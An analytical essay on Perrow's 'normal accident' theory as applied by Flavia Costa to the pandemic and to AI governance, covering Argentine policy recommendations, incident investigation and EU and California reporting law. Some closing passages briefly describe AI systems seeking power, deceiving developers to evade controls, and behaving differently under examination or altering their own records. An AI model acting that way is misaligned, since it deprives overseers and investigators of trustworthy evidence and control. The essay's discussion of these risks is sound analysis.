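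The computer chip shortage, which is not Costa's example, arose from an interaction that hardly anyone expected. Carmakers cancelled their chip orders when sales collapsed in early 2020. People working and studying at home were buying laptops, so chipmakers gave the freed capacity to electronics firms. Car sales then recovered sooner than the carmakers had planned, and in 2021 assembly lines stood idle because they lacked cheap components. Each company had made a sensible decision. This comes close to a system accident, although the links ran between industries, where Perrow had come to expect looser connections. The delays also lasted for months, which gave firms far more time to look for substitutes than a reactor operator has to respond to a failure.

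The failure in the hospitals, by contrast, is easy to explain. More patients arrived than the available beds, staff and equipment could handle. Covello and colleagues report that the WHO had warned in 2005 that a pandemic would overwhelm health services, that medical supplies would run short, that the most exposed countries had poor early-warning systems and that nobody had tested the preventive measures. They add that the major economies had underinvested in health for years. Argentina had reduced its health ministry to a secretariat in 2018, with a loss of money and autonomy. The new government restored the ministry only in December 2019, three months before it had to manage the emergency.

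Vilardo asks whether the pandemic was foreseeable and sets aside the films and the 2015 Bill Gates talk that people rediscovered during lockdown, since these feed speculation and attract audiences but do little to explain the present. The WHO's warnings are harder to set aside because the organization identified particular weaknesses that officials could have repaired. By Perrow's strict standard, the hospitals' failure therefore belongs with Bhopal among the avoidable disasters.

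A decent reply is that governments neglect preparation regularly enough for the neglect to count as a property of the system. The WHO had also explained that governments would probably not act, because preparing for a catastrophe that may never come means moving money into a part of health policy that looks unprofitable. Neglect also tightens the coupling, because a hospital without spare beds or stocks has no buffer when patients arrive faster than they leave. So neglect and system failure need not be rival explanations. But the reply does not show that the accident was inevitable, since a government that pays for spare beds changes the system, and governments can be persuaded to do so or voted out.

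The word "normal" may make the argument less persuasive. In an article on the pandemic, the Spanish essayist Alba Rico (2021) observes that people find it normal both for a plane to fly and for it to crash, and that they can treat democracy and a coup in the same way. A reader who understands "normal accident" in this everyday sense will think nobody is to blame. Costa plainly does not mean that. In her essay on virtualisation, she writes that the weakening of essential infrastructure, including health, education and formal employment, threw us into the pandemic. But this argument is about political choices, and she could make it equally well without Perrow's concept.

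### The accident investigators' version

On 14 August 2020, less than four months after Costa's article, Covello and Marcelo Muro published "Análisis sistémico de la pandemia del coronavirus. Un accidente normal". Covello taught accident analysis at the transport safety board, and Muro later advised the board on its COVID-19 report. Sosa (2022), in *Razonamiento sistémico matricial en sistemas sociotécnicos aplicado al transporte ferroviario*, explains that they take the sociotechnical system in which the pandemic developed, break it down into its elements and then analyse these. Starting from a system's parts is closer to Perrow's own practice than starting from an era, as Costa had done.

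Sosa, a railway investigator at the board, built a tool from the questions their study raised. He lists the factors in an accident (vehicle, track, staff, rules, weather and so on) as both the rows and the columns of a table, so that each cell stands for a possible link. Nine factors give 72 links between different factors, and each cell can be expanded into a smaller table. With this tool, an investigator considers connections that a search for one cause would miss. It also shows a weakness of any systemic reading of the pandemic. Almost everything in a society can be connected with everything else, and a table of possible links does not show which ones caused the damage.

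In his 2023 article, Covello groups the pandemic with Bhopal, Chernobyl and the dioxin cloud that covered the Italian town of Seveso in 1976 because, in his view, such events lead governments to declare states of exception. After Seveso, Italy suspended its ban on abortion for pregnant women exposed to the cloud, and in 2020 governments restricted movement and assembly. Covello thus classifies accidents by their consequences, whereas Perrow, who leaves out Bhopal and Chernobyl, classifies them by their mechanism. Covello does mention a mechanism, tight coupling between different production systems, but he does not trace it through the pandemic. He also quotes Costa's definition of the Tecnoceno, so by 2023 their agreement is no longer independent.

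The safety board avoided the problem of definition by investigating the pandemic as an "exceptional event", meaning one of unusual gravity that affects the basic functions of society, whether or not it is an accident. Its staff used surveys and interviews to study how regulators, operators and unions had kept transport running, mainly between March and August 2020, and drew lessons for future crisis plans. Boards in Finland and the Netherlands had taken on similar work. Covello argues for such inquiries on the grounds that great accidents change how people think about safety. The Seveso accident led to a European directive on industrial hazards in 1982, which legislators revised in 1996 and again after a chemical plant exploded in Toulouse in 2001. Such inquiries are probably the best answer to the worry about the word "normal", since investigators who use it can still ask who decided what.

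### The shock of virtualisation

Costa examines the accident's effects as well as its causes. She uses the term "shock of virtualisation" for the rapid move of ordinary activities onto digital platforms during the lockdowns, which Flores Campos calls the "shock of digitalisation". People who had never done so before used a screen to attend school, see a doctor or obtain a permit to leave the house. Costa chose the word "shock" to convey both the speed of the change and the expectation that the public would accept a crude remedy because nothing else was available. The word recalls the shock policies of economic reformers, who use a society's confusion and exhaustion to benefit particular groups.

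Costa writes that citizens paid for the telephones, electricity and internet connections, and handed over biometric and behavioural data on terms they could not refuse. She cites *Forbes* figures showing that 25 of the world's richest people, most of them in telecommunications, social networks and online commerce, added 255 billion dollars to their fortunes in about two months. Share prices had collapsed in March 2020, so part of this gain was a recovery. More than 40 per cent of the world's population had no internet access, and the shock excluded them.

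Costa could make more of Perrow here. When schools, clinics and government offices all move onto the services of a few companies, a fault in one of those services can stop them all together. The response to one accident therefore leaves these institutions more tightly coupled when the next one happens. Costa does draw on Perrow's later book *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) to recommend relying on many providers that support one another instead of a few giants, because this adds redundancy. This is compatible with Perrow's distrust of backups at nuclear plants, because a backup valve adds parts to the same machine, whereas a second provider can take over from outside, as long as the two have no hidden dependence on the same equipment.

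Costa therefore wants Argentina to have more national infrastructure, such as the planned Humboldt cable across the Pacific, along with provincial cooperatives and open-source software for public administration. She also wants the large internet companies to invest in health and education. She contrasts these proposals with the programme that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, put forward in 2020. Schmidt's priorities were remote health care, remote learning and broadband, and Cuomo asked what all the physical classrooms were for. Costa suspects such plans would take money from the services whose weakness had made the pandemic so damaging.

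Rilla doubts most claims that the pandemic was unprecedented, but he agrees with Costa about the screens. He thinks the new element was a worldwide event that people followed in real time while confined to their homes. He describes several events that happened at the same time, including confinement, the strengthening of national governments and constant communication, and that caused far more disturbance together than they would have separately. He does not use Perrow's terms, but in his account the unexpected interactions arose in the reaction to the virus, as they did in the chip shortage.

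Costa hoped the disruption would be useful. She told Osorio and colleagues that the pandemic, like the year 2001, opened a creative moment for asking where we are, how we got here and where we want to go. In 2001, the attacks of 11 September and Argentina's economic and political collapse turned her circle of writers towards political philosophy, and they translated or promoted authors such as Giorgio Agamben and Paolo Virno. The comparison is convincing for a group of intellectuals, and her own book is evidence of it. It is more doubtful that the wider society used the moment. Costa wanted people to be able to decide when to accept digitalisation and when to refuse it, yet in her later essay she cites 2023 figures showing that internet users in Chile, Brazil and Argentina spent between eight and a half and nine hours a day online. In the same essay she calls these the years "between accidents",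 after the coronavirus and around the time new AI systems reached the general public.

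## What the accident framing implies for governing artificial intelligence

Costa ended her book with a call to prevent the next normal accidents, which she expected to come from artificial intelligence built for unsustainable competition. In her later essay, she asks which accidents are specific to AI, as derailments are to the railway. This is the sixth of eight research questions she lists for the social sciences, and she leaves it open.

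Costa (2024) comes closest to an example in *Cinco propuestas para el Tecnoceno*, where she calls the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 a normal accident. On her account, an AI program reacted wrongly to an unexpected situation and a trillion dollars vanished in nine minutes. American regulators traced the fall to a cruder program, a selling algorithm that a fund manager had set to keep pace with trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Prices recovered most of their losses within half an hour. The case still fits Perrow's theory better than anything else on Costa's lists, because the programs interacted in a way that surprised their owners and too fast for anyone to step in. The main futures contract stopped falling after the exchange's computers halted trading for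 five seconds. Designers had built in that buffer beforehand, as Perrow advises for tightly coupled systems.

Costa says we live "between accidents", which seems to make the mass release of new AI systems a second accident after the pandemic, even though companies launched ChatGPT and its rivals on purpose and nothing broke. Her remark makes more sense alongside the shock of virtualisation, because the chatbots entered digital surroundings that people could no longer easily leave. She calls these surroundings a *mundoambiente*, or "world-environment".

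### What counts as an AI accident

Between July and November 2023, Costa directed a study for Argentina Futura, a programme in the office of the country's cabinet chief. *Desafíos e impactos de la inteligencia artificial* (Costa, Rodríguez and colleagues) covers jobs and the creative industries as well as risk. Covello, who had called the pandemic a normal accident in 2020, handled risk and safety with Iago Novidelsky, a colleague at the transport safety board. In December, *Desafíos de la Inteligencia Artificial generativa* (Costa, Mónaco and colleagues, 2023) presented the analytical framework in the journal *Question/Cuestión*.

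Neither text formally defines an AI accident. The study's glossary comes closest. It starts from emergence, which means whatever appears when the parts of a system work together. Designers want only some of these effects and foresee only some of them. A smartphone lets people talk, as its makers intended. Making its battery uses up and salinates fresh water, which the makers could foresee but nobody wants. The phone may also give its owner a feeling of company that nobody planned. The glossary treats an accident as an emergent function of the system, whether or not designers anticipated it. Costa and colleagues call this a normal accident and credit Perrow, but he reserves the term for interactions that nobody anticipated.

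For practical purposes they turn to the European Union's draft AI Act, as amended by the European Parliament in June 2023. The draft defined a "serious incident" as a malfunction that caused, or could have caused, death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. This definition classifies events by their consequences rather than by their mechanism, which is sensible for a reporting rule because hardly anyone knows the mechanism when the report is due.

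The study also treats two schools that have long disagreed as if they agreed. It links the European draft to the thinking of high-reliability organisations and cites Perrow in support. Costa and her colleagues need the high-reliability school's optimism for their programme, but Perrow does not share it.

### What they borrow from aviation safety

Spanish uses one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security, which aviation treats separately. Safety concerns accidents that arise from the system's own operation, and security concerns crime, sabotage and hacking. Most of the study's proposals are about safety and follow the standard cycle of risk management in dangerous industries: staff identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is and how many people it exposes, decide whether the risk is tolerable, reduce it if necessary, and keep monitoring it. The Argentine law that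 created the transport safety board defines safety as a state in which this process holds risk at or below an acceptable level, so some risk always remains. Monitoring matters because a system in daily use can come to behave differently from the one that engineers tested, which safety specialists call practical drift.

The two texts distinguish a legal approach from a systemic one. Under the legal approach, a court looks for the cause of an incident and the person responsible, then imposes a penalty or compensation. Under the systemic approach, investigators ask what triggered the incident, what else contributed and where the defences failed, then make recommendations. International aviation rules make the same distinction by setting prevention as the sole objective of an accident investigation. Costa and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, but they complain that engineers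 often treat law as the only social science worth consulting.

They also argue, following the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, that codes of ethics achieve little without binding accountability. They report his suggestion that developers of high-risk AI should be licensed, just as states license other risky professions. They want several layers of defence throughout the system, including documentation of models and data, transparent reviews and independent audits.

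### Three scales

To sort out a confused public debate, the team divides AI into three scales.

| Scale | Main actors | Examples | Risks include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | Large technology companies | Large language models, social media algorithms | Existential risk, military build-up, disinformation |
| Meso | Governments and intergovernmental bodies | Detection of welfare fraud, drafting of court rulings | Bias, surveillance, impersonation |
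| Micro | Smaller firms and local public bodies | Laser calibration, intensive-care monitors | Poor data, opacity |

They place public policy at the meso scale. They think Argentina can influence the macro scale only indirectly, and that the micro scale does not seem to need its own rules. The intensive-care monitor fits that last claim poorly, because a local device can kill a patient. The table ranks systems by the size of the organisation behind them, which is a poor guide to how much harm a failure would do.

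Their main example of an AI incident is SyRI, software the Dutch government used between 2014 and 2019 to detect welfare fraud. They report that six organisations sued in 2018 and that a court ruled against the system in 2020 because it was too opaque and collected too much data. They add that about 10,000 families had lost benefits and had to repay earlier ones, and that the country's leaders resigned over the scandal in 2021. This account confuses two separate cases. The court did stop SyRI, but the leaders resigned after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a different risk model.

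SyRI did roughly what Dutch legislation allowed, and a lawsuit ended it, so the law can prevent future harm as well as punish past harm. The benefits scandal would suit a systemic investigation much better than SyRI would, because it combined a biased risk model with harsh repayment rules and courts that long upheld them. But officials had chosen those rules, and Perrow would probably classify the scandal as an avoidable disaster.

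### The fifteen recommendations

Before making their proposals, Costa and colleagues compared the European draft with the voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. They call the European approach proactive and the American one reactive. The labels are a little unfair, because the American framework also calls for companies to manage risks before anything goes wrong, though it doesn't oblige them to. Their criticism of how it handles testing is stronger. They think the checks just before a system enters real use may be the main line of defence, and they point out that the American framework only recommends that the testers be different people from the builders. They also describe these checks as tightly coupled to the first planning stage, because a wrong assumption at that stage can spoil the test results.

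Argentina issued its own recommendations for trustworthy AI in June 2023. The team approves of the recommendations for covering a system's whole life cycle and requiring that a human always be ultimately responsible, but objects that they are voluntary and do not provide for investigating accidents.

Three of the study's fifteen recommendations deal directly with safety. Argentina should adopt a risk scale that classes uses as prohibited, high-risk or limited-risk. It should appoint authorities to make rules, inspect, certify, monitor, receive reports and investigate incidents. It should also encourage the study of incidents in critical fields, namely health, communication, work, justice and government decisions. The team suggests a permanent group of investigators, perhaps at CamIA, an AI centre then planned for the University of Buenos Aires.

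The first general recommendation is a coordinated national initiative, because the team found nine parts of the executive working on AI without coordination. Among other things, the initiative would draft regulation and train specialists in risk and incident investigation, as well as "bilingual" experts who understand both the technology and its social effects. The team also recommends that the government review existing laws on data protection, open access, copyright and the environment, since each affects a different layer of an AI system, and strengthen the country's presence in bodies such as the World Trade Organization.

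The team asks for interdisciplinary training that includes safety and security, and for laboratories around the country to keep talented people from leaving. It also asks for a permanent Latin American forum with an up-to-date map of regulations, infrastructure, institutions and experts.

Three more recommendations concern information. Researchers should identify the AI systems that select content or place advertising, regulators should assess their risks, and every impact assessment should cover communication rights. Developers might then have to provide human oversight, content filters, ways for users to flag problems, and incident reports. The last three recommendations concern work. The team wants a database of job tasks that matches Argentina's classification of occupations, research on how generative AI affects them, and plans to help the most exposed workers move to new jobs or new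 forms of the same job. It estimates that 29 per cent of Argentine occupations are exposed to language models.

Reporting law has changed since the draft EU AI Act that the team analysed, and the following comparison is not Costa's. The draft gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, and it covered incidents that might have led to harm as well as those that did. The final Act covers only incidents that led to harm, and gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report them, or 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed a delay. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier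 developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Even if nobody is hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Both laws therefore provide much of the notification that the Argentine team wanted, but neither sets up a standing body of independent accident investigators. European providers investigate their own incidents first, and California's office is to publish only anonymised summaries.

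### Investigation as a source of knowledge

Costa values independent accident investigations for the knowledge they produce as well as for prevention. She told Santorcuato that investigating accidents is an epistemological matter as well as a legal one, because it lets a country recover information locally. Such investigations put her philosophy of the accident into practice. Latin America, she argues, supplies the digital economy with lithium, data, outsourced programmers and people who train AI, and supplies scholars elsewhere with cases to study, while the theories come from the north. A team that investigates a failure in Buenos Aires learns how the system works under local conditions without waiting for someone abroad to explain it.

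Accidents open otherwise closed systems to outside scrutiny. Few outsiders would have learned about the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island if a presidential commission had not examined the plant. The AWS outage shows the limits of this scrutiny, since the company itself wrote the detailed account and chose what to publish. Language models add another difficulty because, according to the study's glossary, even specialists cannot fully interpret their inner workings. Investigators could still establish who tested a model, on which data, and who ignored a warning, but they might never find out why it produced a particular answer.

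Aviation suggests that a country can investigate systems it does not build. Most countries make no airliners, yet the state where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the state of the manufacturer sends a representative. But those investigators have the wreckage, the flight recorders and a widely accepted treaty. An Argentine team investigating an American chatbot would have only what users had seen and whatever the company agreed to hand over. The recommendations would create the authority but do not spell out a power to demand logs from a foreign developer. Without that power, the authority could do serious work only on systems that local institutions run themselves.

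### Regional law and the race at the top

Costa argues that Latin American countries should address this weakness together. She told Santorcuato that the region needs a common legal framework, with safety policies, a shared strategy for natural resources and a stronger position in international negotiations, especially over personal data. At the time, she thought Chile, which had passed a law on "neurorights" to protect mental privacy, was responding better than Argentina.

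Costa is less sure that anyone could enforce such laws. Even with a solid framework, she says, governments need the strength to apply it, and she suspects that only the region as a whole could have enough. At present, a person in dispute with Google is expected to sue alone, which she considers hopelessly unequal. Argentina's record also gives grounds for doubt. Its 2019 national AI plan lapsed after a change of government and the start of the pandemic, and another new government took office within weeks of the study's completion. Costa therefore suggests starting with networks of specialists and officials in each country, which don't require a major agreement.

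Costa's remarks in *One controversy in Artificial Intelligence is the tension between development and security*, an interview summary from the Latin American Council of Social Sciences (CLACSO), make the task look harder. She says that states used to seem like the macro scale but have become the meso, or middle, scale, and that their decisions in a region such as Latin America do not reach many of the discussions about companies like OpenAI. A regional bloc could at least make access to its market depend on cooperation with investigators, which a small country could not do very convincingly alone.

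Costa also told CLACSO that she does not consider existential risk a false controversy. She finds it unusual that the industry has taken up this debate itself instead of leaving it to civil society. She thinks corporate competition and the geopolitics of defence sometimes push development into a race without the necessary safeguards. In the *Question/Cuestión* article, which gives the theory behind this view, Costa and colleagues borrow the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's idea of a "technical code", the historical orientation that guides how people design technology, and note that under capitalism this code is competitive.

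The study's glossary also quotes an opponent, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who said in 2023 that an advanced AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who realised it was unsafe would not build it. In Perrow's terms, LeCun assumes loose coupling. Costa could reply, drawing on her two main ideas about AI, that a society that depends on a system for its daily business cannot easily switch it off, and that a company that expects a rival to build the unsafe version has a reason to build it first.

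### Can anyone investigate away the inevitable?

Normal accidents are inevitable only while a system keeps its form, so investigating them is useful when it leads to recommendations that change that form. Investigators have helped to make air travel far safer, although Perrow's chart groups it with nuclear power. It helped that crashes and near misses were common enough to learn from, and that even the worst crash left the rest of aviation intact.

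Cloud outages and wrongful benefit decisions share these features, so the method suits the meso scale, where the Argentine team wants to use it. It would work very poorly for existential risk, because nobody would be left to apply the lessons. Investigators could study only near misses, which the final EU definition of a serious incident excludes.

Perrow would ask whether society should restrict or give up some AI systems, as he proposed for DNA research and nuclear power, but the study avoids this question. The bans in the European draft concern manipulation, social scoring and mass surveillance, which do harm even when they work perfectly. The team does not propose to ban any system because it is too complex and too tightly coupled to control. The *Question/Cuestión* article does report a proposal of that kind from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, to keep AI away from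 tasks such as supervising critical infrastructure unless its developers can show that it is safe. For Argentina, however, Costa and colleagues prefer rules that reduce harm without obstructing development.

That is an understandable choice for a government hoping for growth and exports, but it implicitly puts AI among the technologies that Perrow would tolerate and improve, and that classification needs an argument. Loosening the coupling would be a middle course, but it is not among the fifteen recommendations. Automatic halts like the one in the Flash Crash would help, as would the independent providers that Costa recommended after the pandemic.

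### Misuse and unintended goals

Using AI to spread propaganda or design a weapon is a deliberate act, not an accident. The study treats malicious intervention as a matter of security, which its risk management covers only "to a certain extent". Perrow's theory helps even less, since nobody intends a system accident. Investigators can still ask why the safeguards failed to stop an attacker, but attackers, unlike metal fatigue, adapt to the investigators' recommendations.

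AI systems that pursue unintended goals are a harder case. Costa and colleagues explain that designers cannot specify everything they want, so they use simpler objectives that leave out important restrictions. A system may also develop intermediate goals, such as acquiring power, that become apparent only when people use it in new situations. This can happen without anything breaking, so it fits the glossary's loose idea of unwanted emergence much better than Perrow's definition, which requires several failures. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, whose work the glossary cites, has long argued that accidents can arise among components that all work as specified. Her argument is probably a better foundation for this part of Costa's programme.

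Accident investigators assume that evidence does not change, but that assumption might fail with artificial intelligence. At Three Mile Island, anyone who later took the equipment apart could find out why the valve light had been wrong. A model that behaves differently under examination, or that alters its own records, would corrupt the evidence. Investigators would then need logs that the model cannot access, and the logging would have to be in place before the accident.
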